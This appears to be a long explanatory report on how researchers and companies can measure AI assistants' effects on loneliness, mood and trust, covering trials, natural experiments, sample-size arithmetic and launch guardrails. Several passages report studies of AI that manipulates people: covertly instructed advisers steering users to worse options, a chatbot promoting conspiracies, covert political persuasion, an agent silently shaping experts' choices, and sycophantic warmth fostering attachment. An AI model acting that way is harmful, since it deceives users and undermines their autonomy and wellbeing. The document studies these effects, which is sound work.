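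These results suggest that ratings collected after a session can mislead companies, especially when they come from new users. A team that let people try a warm and a cold version once would find an advantage in engagement ratings almost three times as large as the one that remained after 20 sessions. The team could avoid part of this problem by comparing people who have each used only one version for several weeks. Helpfulness ratings are less affected, because the two kinds of AI scored about the same from the beginning and the gap didn't change significantly over the month.

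Waiting a month wouldn't reveal the attachment, though, because an engagement rating measures liking and not wanting. A team has to ask about wanting separately. Liking and attachment both peaked at moderate warmth, and the warmest version put people off, so a company that adjusted its assistant's warmth until ratings stopped rising would probably end up close to the version that people find hardest to leave. Many companies may already be moving towards that version. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was about a quarter of the way from their unmodified model to the warmest one, and that models had been getting warmer since 2023.

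Emotional conversations increased reliance on the AI by 8.6 points compared with political ones, while warmth increased it by 2.7. Reliance included acting on the AI's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. People also rated the emotional conversations 4.3 points less helpful. Making an assistant less warm may therefore do little to reduce reliance if people still bring it their personal problems.

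### Two weeks without AI

Trials that ask people to start using a chatbot can't show what years of ordinary use have done, and people who have never used one are becoming hard to find. Between May and July 2026, Zhao and colleagues instead randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or for one day. The participants used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and 84.4% used it mostly for productivity.

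A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Participants completed repeated surveys on loneliness, mood and wellbeing. Each day, they also reported how many people they had interacted with and how long they had spent socialising and working.

The two-week group's loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more than the control group's, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. They also interacted with more people in person (0.18 SD) and felt better supported (0.10 SD). There was no significant effect on mood or broader wellbeing. Two weeks after people had gone back to AI, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD, but this estimate is too imprecise to show that the difference had grown.

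According to the abstract, the break also significantly increased the time people spent socialising. Over the whole two weeks, the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), but the gap between the groups widened significantly from day to day. Time spent working didn't change noticeably, so the extra socialising doesn't seem to have replaced work.

Zhao and colleagues think AI displaces small exchanges that people wouldn't normally count as social life. Without AI, some participants asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues. Tom, the night-shift dispatcher, might phone his brother about a wiring diagram and end up talking about football. But only 7.7% of the two-week group's written answers mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Others mentioned having more free time or being less distracted during conversations,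 which people might also say after giving up social media.

The effect of a break from AI on loneliness was unrelated to how much time people said they spent on AI each day, although heavy users would be expected to benefit most if AI use displaces human contact. The effect was larger among people who had had their accounts for longer. Perhaps habits built up over years matter more than minutes per day, but people are also poor judges of how long they spend on an app, and such errors would hide a real link.

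#### How solid is the result?

Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, points out that the researchers had planned the trial to detect effects of at least 0.30 SD, three times the effect they found. The reported p-value of 0.028 implies a plausible range of about 0.01 to 0.19 SD. When a trial can only just detect an effect, a significant result tends to be an overestimate. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, for example, the result would have been significant only if chance had raised the estimate to about 0.09 SD or more.

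The researchers also changed their main analysis. They had registered a plan to compare the first survey with the last, but instead used a model that also includes the surveys in between. They report that the planned method gave estimates of similar size and direction.

More people dropped out of the control group. In the two-week group, 85.9% completed the final survey of the break, compared with 74.3% of the controls, who stood to receive much less money. If the controls had completed it at the same rate, about 37 more of them would have finished. In a simple comparison, those 37 would have to be about 0.74 SD less lonely than the other controls to cancel out the whole effect, which is unlikely. But a difference of only about 0.1 SD would make the result statistically insignificant.

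Of those who completed the final survey, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the control group had stayed off AI for as long as they were supposed to. The main analysis includes those who did not, so it probably slightly understates the effect of a complete break. If the 19% of the two-week group who did not comply got no benefit, the effect on the rest would be about 0.12 SD.

The participants had all agreed to go without AI for $40 a week. People who couldn't bear to stop would have refused, and a break may affect them most, for better or worse.

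### What people expect

People assigned to go two weeks without ChatGPT know which group they are in, unlike patients in a good drug trial, who don't know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo. They may feel better because they expect to, or may give the answers they think the researchers want. If a fifth of a group shift their answers by half a standard deviation (SD) for either reason, the group's average moves by 0.1 SD, as much as the fall in loneliness in the trial by Zhao and colleagues.

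The researchers gave the control group a one-day break partly so that everyone would give up AI for a while, making it harder for participants to guess which group was supposed to improve. This probably helped, but participants who spent two weeks without AI for an $80 bonus would still have known that something was supposed to change, while those who stopped for one day and got $5.71 may not have thought so.

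One result suggests caution about self-reported use. At the follow-up, the two-week group reported spending much less time on AI than the control group did, by 0.43 SD. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups did not differ significantly in time, messages or sessions. This was a rare chance to check participants' answers against their behaviour, and the records didn't clearly support the answers. The logs are noisy and leave out other assistants, though, so they don't prove the answers wrong.

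However, if participants had simply wanted to please the researchers, they would probably have reported a better mood as well, and they didn't. The French results are also hard to attribute to hopeful expectations, because people enjoyed their conversations and still reported more loneliness. If participants had heard that chatbots isolate people, though, they may have expected to feel lonelier, which could explain the results.

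Researchers can reduce the problem without hiding the treatment. They could ask people beforehand what they expect and check whether the effect appears only in those who expected it. In a deactivation trial, a third group could give up something else for two weeks, such as online shopping, to show how much of the effect comes from accepting a challenge and being paid for it. Companies can address the problem more easily because users usually don't know which version of an assistant they have. For the same reason, the problem is less serious for the comparison between warm and cold AI than for a comparison between AI and no AI.

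### How the results fit together

A chatbot can relieve loneliness for an evening but slightly increase it over a month. Suppose each conversation makes Tom feel better for an hour but a little less likely to ring his brother. Researchers who questioned him after a conversation would find a benefit, while those who came back after four weeks might find a small harm, and both findings would be correct. The French and American trials support this account, since people who added AI conversations saw less of others and people who gave up AI saw more of them.

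The trials that found no difference don't contradict this. The Replika trial was too small to detect effects of 0.1 SD or less, and the trial by Fang and colleagues compared ChatGPT users only with one another. The results on mood do conflict. In a French trial, Fréget and colleagues found more depressive feelings among people who talked to AI, while Zhao and colleagues found no significant improvement in mood among Americans who gave it up. The French trial was about 20 times larger, so it could detect much smaller effects. It also asked participants to have personal conversations with AI, whereas most of the Americans were giving up AI help with their work.

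Most of the trials found little or no benefit. The treatment trials are the main exception, probably because of whom they recruited and how they used the AI. Each result in the table compares the product in the second column with the alternative in the third. None of these trials kept people in their assigned groups for longer than 12 weeks.

| Trial | Product or change | Comparison | Duration | Result |
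|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | AI companion | Videos, journal, task assistant or human stranger | About 15 minutes | Less lonely than with the other activities, similar to a stranger |
| UBC | Supportive chatbot | Human peer or journal | 2 weeks | Less effective against loneliness than a peer, no better than a journal |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika | Word games | 3 weeks | No significant difference in loneliness or social health |
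| ReachMD | Conversational AI as treatment | Therapy or control group | 12 weeks | Less anxiety, higher wellbeing |
| Fréget and colleagues | Daily personal chats with any AI | Usual behaviour | 4 weeks | More loneliness, lower life satisfaction, more dinners alone |
| Fang and colleagues | ChatGPT by voice or on set topics | ChatGPT by text or on free topics | 4 weeks | No significant difference in loneliness, contact or dependence |
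| Kirk and colleagues | Warm AI | Cold AI | 4 weeks | More attachment, no gain in emotional health |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Agreeable AI | Neutral AI | 3 weeks | Less satisfaction with real-life contact, no change in emotional wellbeing |
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days without AI assistants | One day without | 2 weeks | Less loneliness, more contact in person, no change in mood |

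## Can a change in a population's mood or trust be traced to one assistant?

In a trial, researchers decide who uses the chatbot. A health ministry that sees loneliness rise in a national survey does not have that control, and neither does a company blamed for the rise. Economists have come fairly close to tracing a decline in students' mental health to Facebook. Tracing such a decline to an AI assistant is harder, mainly because the effect is probably small and almost everyone could start using the product at once.

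### A small effect in a large population

Suppose that heavy use of an assistant lowers people's mood by 0.1 SD and that 5% of adults use it heavily. The average mood of the whole population then falls by:

0.05 × 0.1 SD = 0.005 SD

A ministry might survey 2,000 people before the assistant comes out and 2,000 others a year later. Even if nobody's mood changes, the two averages will differ a little because the surveys reach different people. The standard error, which is the typical size of this chance difference, is:

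√(1/2,000 + 1/2,000) SD ≈ 0.03 SD

Chance alone therefore moves the result about six times as much as the assistant does. The ministry would need about 630,000 people in each survey to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. Even if the heavy users' mood fell by a full standard deviation, the ministry would detect the drop in the national average only about one time in three with two surveys of 2,000 people.

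Surveying only heavy users avoids the dilution, and about 1,600 of them per survey would be enough to detect a change of 0.1 SD. But there are no heavy users to survey before the release, and a year later they are a self-selected group.

### Other changes at the same time

Larger surveys reduce chance differences, but they don't remove other causes. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found that in the weeks before the 2020 US election, Republicans' emotional state was 0.48 SD better than Democrats', after adjusting for other demographics. If a second survey happened to include one percentage point more Republicans and one point fewer Democrats, the average would rise by about 0.005 SD, enough to cancel out the assistant's entire effect. Pollsters can correct for party, but they can't correct for every other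 factor that matters as much.

Trends that began before chatbots are also much larger. By one index that Allcott and colleagues cite, young people's emotional state worsened by 0.37 SD between 2008 and 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that period. The decline averaged about 0.026 SD a year, five times the effect in the example.

Even if a ministry could trace a change to AI in general, it would still have to work out which assistant was responsible. Many people use several. Zhao and colleagues had to block more than thirty assistants to keep people off AI for two weeks. If nearly everyone who uses ChatGPT also uses Gemini, a survey can't separate their effects. Users also switch between products. A company that makes its assistant less clingy may find fewer dependent users in its data only because those users have moved to a companion app.

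The product also changes while its name stays the same. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users after protests, and then announced that developers would lose access to it in February 2026. Someone who told a survey in both 2025 and 2026 that they used ChatGPT every day may have been talking to models with quite different conversational styles. Besides the product's name, researchers need the dates and model versions, which often only the company has.

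### Effects on people who don't use the product

Tom, the night-shift dispatcher, calls his brother less than he used to. His brother may be lonelier as a result, even if he has never opened a chatbot. Economists call such effects on other people spillovers, which make comparisons between users and non-users misleading.

Suppose an assistant makes heavy users, who are 5% of the population, 0.10 SD lonelier. Each of them has two friends who don't use it, and these friends, another 10% of the population, become 0.06 SD lonelier because they get fewer calls. Comparing the users with their friends shows a gap of only 0.04 SD, less than half of the harm to users. The average effect across the population is 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.06 = 0.011 SD, more than double the 0.005 SD that comes from users alone.

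The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in the newsletter After Babel that correlations between individual social media use and mental health probably understate the harm. He describes a trap in which each girl might be worse off if she alone quit Instagram, although all girls would be better off if everyone quit. The trap is likely to be weaker for chatbots, because people without one aren't left out of social events. But someone who gives up an assistant to talk to friends instead may find that the friends are busy talking to their own assistants.

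Spillovers can also be good. If an assistant helps an anxious father calm down, his children benefit, and a comparison between users and non-users would miss that as well.

### Facebook's spread through US colleges

*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) is the best precedent for tracing a change in mental health to one product. Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and opened to the general public in September 2006. In between, it reached US colleges one after another, and most students at each college joined quickly. The paper combines the dates Facebook arrived at 775 colleges with 17 waves of a national survey of students' health.

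Their method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose that poor mental health rises from 40 to 44 points at colleges that get Facebook and from 38 to 40 at colleges still waiting for it. The second group shows what would have happened anyway, so the estimated effect is:

(44 − 40) − (40 − 38) = 2 points

The method allows for the two groups starting at different levels, and for a recession making all students unhappier. But it assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without Facebook. If Facebook had gone first to colleges where students were already becoming more stressed, the estimate would be wrong. Braghieri and colleagues tested this assumption partly by allowing early and late colleges to follow different steady trends, and partly by comparing students at the same college who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time.

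Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22% of the effect of losing a job. This is equivalent to the share of students with depression rising from 25% to 27%. The harm was largest among students whose age, sex and other fixed characteristics already put them at risk, and it grew with longer exposure. Students who lived off campus and could see what they were missing were among the worst affected, which suggests that unfavourable comparison with others was part of the cause.

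The estimate covers whole colleges, including students who never joined, so it captures spillovers. The effect is also fairly easy to detect because so many students joined. An assistant that only 5% of students used heavily would have to be far more harmful to have the same effect on a college.

Braghieri and colleagues also calculated that Facebook could account for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades, under assumptions they describe as relatively strong. The calculation applies the effect of early Facebook to later years, although Facebook had no news feed for most of the period they studied. The 24% is therefore a rough guess, even though the 0.085 SD estimate for the early period is good evidence.

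### Natural experiments with AI

Most of the world could sign up for ChatGPT from the first day, so there is no large group of similar people who had to wait for access. Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, which are events that change some people's access for reasons unrelated to how those people feel.

| Event | Comparison | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered release | Places with the product and places still waiting | Mood would have changed equally in both |
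| Outage | The same users just before and during it | Nothing else upsetting happened in those hours |
| National ban | The country and its neighbours | No other national event moved mood, and people obeyed the ban |
| Age limit | People just under and just over the limit | Nothing else changes at that birthday |
| Withdrawal of a model | Its users and users of other models | Both groups would otherwise have changed equally |

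Without a staggered release, researchers have to construct a comparison group. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) examines whether people began to take their questions to ChatGPT instead of to each other, a form of displacement. It compares Reddit communities whose questions a model can answer directly to other Reddit communities, which serve as controls. After ChatGPT's launch, monthly posts in the first group rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the controls, with a plausible range from a 3.4% fall to a 13.5% rise. Earlier studies found declines of 25% on the programming site Stack Overflow and 8.3% in Reddit advice communities.

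Some of this disagreement may reflect a real difference between communities, since programmers had an unusually good substitute for posting questions. But one group of communities in the Reddit study had been losing posts steadily since 2019, so simply comparing the years before and after ChatGPT's launch would have made it look responsible for that decline. Researchers disagree about whether people post fewer questions, even though questions can be counted exactly, so they will find it even harder to agree on loneliness.

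#### Bans and age limits

In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority made ChatGPT unavailable there for about a month. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) compared the daily output of more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store code, in Italy and other European countries. *Beyond Code* (2025) also uses the ban, and puts the immediate fall in Italian programmers' productivity at 8.7%. Its authors warn that some users got round the ban with a VPN, a service that can make someone appear to be in another country. The estimate averages those people in with the rest:

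Observed effect = true effect × (1 − share who got round the ban)

If 30% of programmers did so, a true fall of 10% would look like 7%.

Neither study measured wellbeing, and the ban would have been a poor test of ChatGPT's effect on it. GitHub keeps a daily record of programmers' activity, and many programmers were already using ChatGPT, but there is no daily record of a country's mood. If 10% of Italians had been using ChatGPT and a third of them got around the ban, an effect of 0.1 SD on the users who lost access would have moved the national average by less than 0.007 SD.

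Another difficulty is that a ban may not reduce use. Saffer (2026), in *Youth Mental Health and School Smartphone Bans*, used a national survey of about 11,500 teenagers a year to study the 21 US states that enforced school phone bans in autumn 2025. Saffer found no clear evidence that the bans improved wellbeing or reduced screen time. If teenagers looked at their screens as much as before, the lack of clear improvement can't show whether screens are harmful. Anyone who studies a ban on chatbots should first check that it reduced chatbot use.

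Age limits allow another comparison. From 25 November 2025, Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. Researchers could compare people a month short of their eighteenth birthday with people a month past it, who should be almost identical in other ways. Turning 18 also changes other things, such as what people may buy and sign, but researchers could account for this by subtracting the difference in mood or trust between the same age groups in earlier years.

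The age limit is also hard to enforce. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) notes that young people can easily sign up with a false age. Suppose 10% of 17-year-olds want to use the app and half of those lie about their age. The limit then keeps out only 5% of all 17-year-olds, and an average effect of 0.1 SD on those kept out again shrinks to 0.005 SD across the age group.

#### Outages

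An outage takes an assistant away from all its users at once, without warning and usually for reasons unrelated to their mood. It can reveal how much people rely on the assistant. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study of knowledge workers who lost access to language models, builds on the idea that people often notice a technology's nature and scale only when it breaks down.

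Outages are much less useful for measuring wellbeing. A student who can't reach ChatGPT the night before a deadline will be upset, but that shows the effect of an interruption, not of a year's use. The change in mood may also have other causes, because some failures take down many other websites and servers are more likely to fail when demand is unusually high, perhaps during exam season. Users who can switch to Claude in ten seconds lose little. A three-hour outage is also too short for slower changes, such as the recovery of old friendships, to appear.

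### When a companion changes overnight

Researchers studying feelings about AI have used the withdrawal of a model more than any other natural experiment. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which De Freitas and colleagues classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates. In February 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less sycophantic than its predecessor.

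The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika communities and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT ones. Users described their chatbot as "gone" or as having become someone else. Among posts about such losses, about 20% on Replika and 15% on ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

The timing makes it very likely that the updates caused the change in tone. The size of the harm is less certain, because upset people post more. If a ChatGPT community normally has 1,000 posts a month, 200 of them negative, and angry users add 194 negative posts, the negative share rises from 20% to 33% even if nobody else's feelings change. De Freitas also told Boles that Reddit users are probably heavier users than average, and that the researchers measured only people's language and made no clinical assessments.

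Other work shows more clearly what people felt they had lost. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a user who had named a companion Rui wrote that "without the 4o, he's not Rui". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compares Japanese and English comments from just after the switch. One Japanese user "cried all morning", but some people simply thought that GPT-5 reasoned badly. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that people's reactions depended partly on how human they considered the companion and how final the ending seemed.

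The updates are evidence that users were attached to their companions and that a sudden change can harm people. The users' grief doesn't show that having a companion was bad for them. Dog owners grieve too, and few would conclude that they should never have had a dog. To find out whether GPT-4o had been making its users lonelier, someone would have had to follow them for months after they lost it and compare them with users of other models. The first survey would also have had to come before the company announced the withdrawal, because people start grieving when they hear the news.

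Researchers can also study people who start using a companion. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, identified 3,451 Replika users on Reddit by phrases such as "my Replika" and collected their posts from the year before and the year after each person first posted in a Replika community. They matched these users with similar people in three groups: those who discussed chatbots such as ChatGPT, those who discussed voice assistants such as Alexa, and those who posted about neither. They then used difference-in-differences to compare how the groups' posts changed. Replika users focused more on relationships afterwards, but also wrote more about grief, loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts.

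This is a careful use of imperfect data, but the parallel trends assumption is doubtful. People may turn to Replika because they have just lost a partner, and they would then have written more about loneliness even without it. The timing is also a problem, because Yuan and colleagues looked for users in posts from January 2023 onwards, and Replika removed erotic role-play that February. Some people may have joined the discussion because of the update, so part of the grief in their posts could be about losing the old Replika rather than an effect of using it.

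### Paid breaks and the dispute over small correlations

Allcott and colleagues avoided such doubts by randomising. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and paid a randomly chosen 27% of each group to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the 2020 election. They paid the rest to do so for one week. An index of happiness, anxiety and depression improved by 0.060 SD among people who left Facebook and by 0.041 SD among people who left Instagram. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

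Phone data showed that participants who left Facebook spent most of the freed time on other apps, and those who left Instagram spent all of it on other apps. The Instagram result therefore compares Instagram with other apps rather than with time off the phone. A trial that took away only ChatGPT would have the same problem, because many participants would switch to another assistant.

The trial also measures the effect of one person leaving while their friends stay, not the effect of everyone leaving together, which is closer to what Braghieri and colleagues estimated. Both results are unfavorable to Facebook, but they concern different effects and versions of the product about 15 years apart.

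Allcott and colleagues also compared their experimental results with ordinary correlations in the same data. The correlations were wrong in unpredictable directions, so a company can't correct a correlation between chatbot use and mood by subtracting a standard amount.

Researchers had already spent years arguing over correlations between technology use and wellbeing. *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents. Such surveys contain many questions, so researchers can combine them in a huge number of ways and report, perhaps unintentionally, a combination that gives a striking result. Orben and Przybylski instead used specification curve analysis, which runs every defensible version of the analysis and reports them all. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, which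 they thought too little to justify a change in policy.

In *Improving Transparency*, a longer account of the analysis, Orben points out that with so many people, a correlation of less than 0.01 can be statistically significant. Critics objected that the analysis combined television with social media and boys with girls. When other researchers re-ran it for girls and social media alone, the links were several times larger, at −0.11 to −0.24.

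A small share of the variation can also hide a difference that matters. If a fifth of teenagers are heavy users and their wellbeing is 0.15 SD lower than everyone else's, use explains only about 0.4% of the variation:

(0.15 × √(0.2 × 0.8))² = 0.0036

The same thing will happen with AI if researchers combine homework questions and romantic role-play into a single measure called "AI use". It makes sense to study companionship separately, but researchers should choose the groups in advance. Otherwise, they will probably find a worrying result in some group by chance.

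### Trust

People's trust in an assistant, in other people and in institutions can move in different directions. Someone may trust ChatGPT more after it explains a tax form, trust strangers less after reading about fake profiles, and trust the government as much as before. To trace a change to one assistant, survey researchers have to ask about each kind of trust separately, name the assistant, and put the same questions to people who don't use it.

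A fall in trust can be an improvement if people trusted the assistant too much. Suppose people are 90% sure of an assistant's answers to medical questions, but only 75% of the answers are right. After newspapers report some bad mistakes, people's confidence falls to 80%, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy from 15 points to five. If the company then improves the assistant until 90% of its answers are right, people who are still only 80% sure trust it too little.

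Trust can also rise because people have been misled. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. The chatbot could change beliefs in both directions. People who heard the case for the conspiracy reported more trust in AI and found the chatbot more informative than those who heard the case against it. A company that measured only trust would therefore have rated the chatbot that promoted conspiracy theories as the better version.

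Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a similar result from a trial with 233 people. Some of them consulted an adviser secretly instructed to promote a worse option, such as a product with a hard-to-cancel subscription. These advisers raised the odds of preferring a worse option five- to eightfold. Yet 76% to 87% of participants called them helpful, not far below the 87% to 97% for a neutral adviser.

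People's behaviour can reveal trust that they don't report. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent. On several decisions with two defensible answers, a coin flip determined which answer the agent favoured. The specialists chose that answer 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when they explained their choices. If experts in causation overlook this influence, the public will probably struggle to describe it in a survey.

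The accuracy of people's trust in each other is harder to check, but it can be done. Researchers can ask people how likely a stranger is to return a lost wallet, then drop some wallets and count how many are returned. Trust in institutions has no such test. If people trust a health agency less, researchers can't tell from the lower score whether the agency performed badly, an assistant misinformed people, or they read more news.

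Some effects on trust can't be traced to any one assistant. A person who has never used AI may become suspicious of photographs because fakes are common, whichever company's model produced them. Comparing ChatGPT users with other people would not show this effect, because both groups see the same fakes.

### What randomised exposure can detect

A company or university can give people an altered assistant and observe its effects in their daily lives. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) did this with 3,160 people. One group got a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up on its own. A second group got the ordinary chatbot, and a third got the ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

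Eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 SD, or about one percentage point, compared with 0.36 SD, or 21 points, for the single open conversation. The covert chatbot could argue only when someone raised the subject, so it probably had few opportunities to persuade.

The effect of one point is close to the limit of what such a trial can detect. If the three groups were equal in size, the standard error of a simple comparison would be about 0.044 SD, which is larger than the effect. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would reduce the standard error to about 0.026 SD if those opinions had a correlation of 0.8 with their later ones, but the true effect could still plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.085 SD. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that covert persuasion has little effect than that it has any effect.

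Two national polls of 2,000 people each could not have detected a one-point shift among the chatbot's users. The difference between the polls has a margin of error of about three points, and including people who don't use the chatbot would dilute the shift. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI is extremely persuasive in studies but that there is no evidence of this in real life. Tadepalli may well be right that the studies don't carry over, but the lack of visible effects is weak evidence for that, because a one-point shift among users would barely show in national figures. The trial is much better evidence, since it measured the shift directly.

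The result is less reassuring about mood than about politics. Few people bring up a particular economic policy with their assistant, but lonely people bring up their loneliness unprompted, often every night, so an assistant that handles those conversations badly has far more chances to do harm.

A company could run a similar trial for wellbeing and include spillovers by randomising whole regions. It might release a new memory feature in 50 randomly chosen regions, hold it back in 50 others, and survey 1,000 people in each region before and after, whether or not they use the assistant. If average mood in a region normally drifts by about 0.03 SD between surveys, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.03 SD on everyone, but it wouldn't detect one of 0.005 SD. The trial would need 200,000 survey answers, which is a lot for a university but manageable for a company with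 hundreds of millions of users.

The only practical way to estimate effects that small is to measure the effect on users in a trial and multiply it by users' share of the population. The result is a prediction rather than an observation, and it leaves out effects on non-users, but it will usually be more accurate than comparing two national surveys.

### One person's crisis

Whether an assistant changed a country's mood is a separate question from whether it caused one person's breakdown. Airbags have saved many lives and killed a few people, and a study of their average effect on deaths wouldn't settle what happened in one car. An assistant could likewise improve the average user's mood and still cause a death.

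*We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, an Institute for Policy Studies article on Tech Policy Press, mentions two widely known cases. The parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life. A 76-year-old man never came home from a trip to New York to visit an AI persona that Meta had developed. The article acknowledges that it is difficult to establish a causal link between distress and turning to chatbots, but adds that people without earlier mental health conditions also seem to have developed delusions.

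Coincidence is a serious problem with so many users. If an assistant has 800 million users and their suicide rate is 9 per 100,000 a year, roughly the world average, about 1,400 of them will die by suicide each week even if the assistant has no effect on anybody. Many will have used it in their last days, so recent use is not evidence that it contributed.

Evidence about groups can provide a starting point. If heavy use multiplies the risk of a crisis by R, the share of heavy users' crises that would not have happened without it is:

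(R − 1) / R

Suppose heavy use of an assistant raises the yearly risk of a crisis from 10 to 13 in 10,000. Then 3 of every 13 crises among heavy users, or about 23%, are due to the assistant. The risk would have to more than double before a heavy user's crisis was more likely than not to be due to the assistant, which is the usual standard of proof in a civil case. This calculation assumes that heavy users were otherwise at the same risk as everyone else, and that the assistant didn't just bring forward crises that would have happened anyway.

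The details of a case can outweigh this starting point in either direction. Investigators would want the full conversations with their dates, the model version, the person's medical history, and accounts from people who knew them. They would check whether the person or the assistant first raised a dangerous idea, whether the assistant encouraged it or directed the person to help, and whether the person then did what the assistant had suggested. In the New York case, the chatbot clearly played a part in the journey, because the person set out to visit its persona. A long depression that was already getting worse before the first chat would make a causal role for the assistant less likely. This evidence would be of little use for explaining a national trend, which requires a comparison group.

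One person can run an experiment on a problem that comes and goes. Tom could toss a coin each week for ten weeks to decide whether he may chat after midnight, and record how he sleeps. If he sleeps clearly better in the weeks without late chats, the chats are probably part of the cause of his poor sleep, even if sleep in the rest of the country hasn't changed.

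## How should wellbeing results enter launch decisions?

In April 2025, OpenAI's testers were uneasy but its A/B test results were good, and the company had to decide then which to trust. A company can avoid making such a decision on the spot by agreeing, before anyone has seen the results, what would stop a launch.

### Limits agreed in advance

Before the test starts, the team should write down which outcomes it will look at, how long the test will run and what it will do about each possible result. Someone who can choose among 20 outcomes afterwards will nearly always find a few that favour launching.

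The main metric is the outcome the new version is supposed to improve, such as the share of people who got what they came for. A few other outcomes are guardrail metrics, which must not worsen beyond a set limit however much the main metric improves. For a general-purpose assistant, the guardrails might be loneliness, emotional dependence, staying longer than intended and the number of people who come to serious harm.

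The exact rule can change the launch decision. Suppose loneliness rises by 0.02 SD in a test. A company that launches unless loneliness has become significantly worse might go ahead, while one that launches only if the plausible range excludes a rise of more than 0.05 SD might not.

| People per group | Plausible range for the rise | "Not significantly worse" | "Not worse by more than 0.05 SD" |
|---|---|---|---|
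| 1,000 | −0.07 to 0.11 SD | Launch | Keep testing |
| 20,000 | Just above 0 to 0.04 SD | Stop | Launch |

The first company launches when it knows almost nothing about the effect, but stops when it has good evidence that the effect is tiny. Its rule also encourages small tests, because they rarely find anything statistically significant. Under the second rule, a company waits if it knows too little. Someone still has to choose the limit, which is 0.05 here, and a product with hundreds of millions of users needs a stricter limit than one with a few thousand.

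Every extra guardrail makes it harder for a harmless version to pass. If a harmless version has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent guardrails, it will pass all five only about a third of the time. Doubling the number of people in the test raises the chance of passing all five to about 89%.

### Counting cases instead of averaging scores

Suppose a new version raises the share of users who come to serious harm from 0.10% to 0.15%, and each harmed user loses 20 points on a wellbeing scale with an SD of 20. The average falls by 0.0005 × 20, or 0.01 points. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group:

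n ≈ 16 × variance / difference²

The variance is the SD squared, so detecting the fall in the average takes:

16 × 20² / 0.01² = 64,000,000 people per group

The team could instead count the people harmed. Each person then scores either 1 or 0, and the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the average share harmed in the two groups, 0.125%:

16 × 0.00125 × 0.99875 / 0.0005² ≈ 80,000 people per group

Counting cases takes far fewer people than comparing averages, because an average includes everyone's ordinary good and bad weeks, which make it hard to detect the losses of a few. With 80,000 people in each group, the team would expect about 80 cases on the old version and 120 on the new one. Those two groups together are less than 0.02% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. Comparing averages would take two groups of 64 million, or about a seventh of all weekly users.

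The 16 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², which is about 15.7. The resulting sample size gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The rule assumes two equal groups, random assignment, people who don't influence each other, similar variance in both groups and a single comparison at the end. A team that checks every day and stops at the first significant result will get many more false alarms. Adjusting for people's earlier scores would make a difference in the average somewhat easier to detect. If earlier and later scores had a correlation of 0.7, the 64 million would fall to about 33 million, which is still impractical.

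The 80,000 figure is also correct only if the team recognises every case. If the team counted the raw flags from a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, it would need about 890,000 people per group. If clinicians checked the roughly 2,000 people flagged and were always right, it would need about 89,000 per group.

Small companies can't do this. Even if a companion app with 50,000 users put half of them in each group, the test would reliably detect only a doubling of serious harm. These companies have to rely more on simulated conversations and expert reviewers before launch.

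### Testing with vulnerable users

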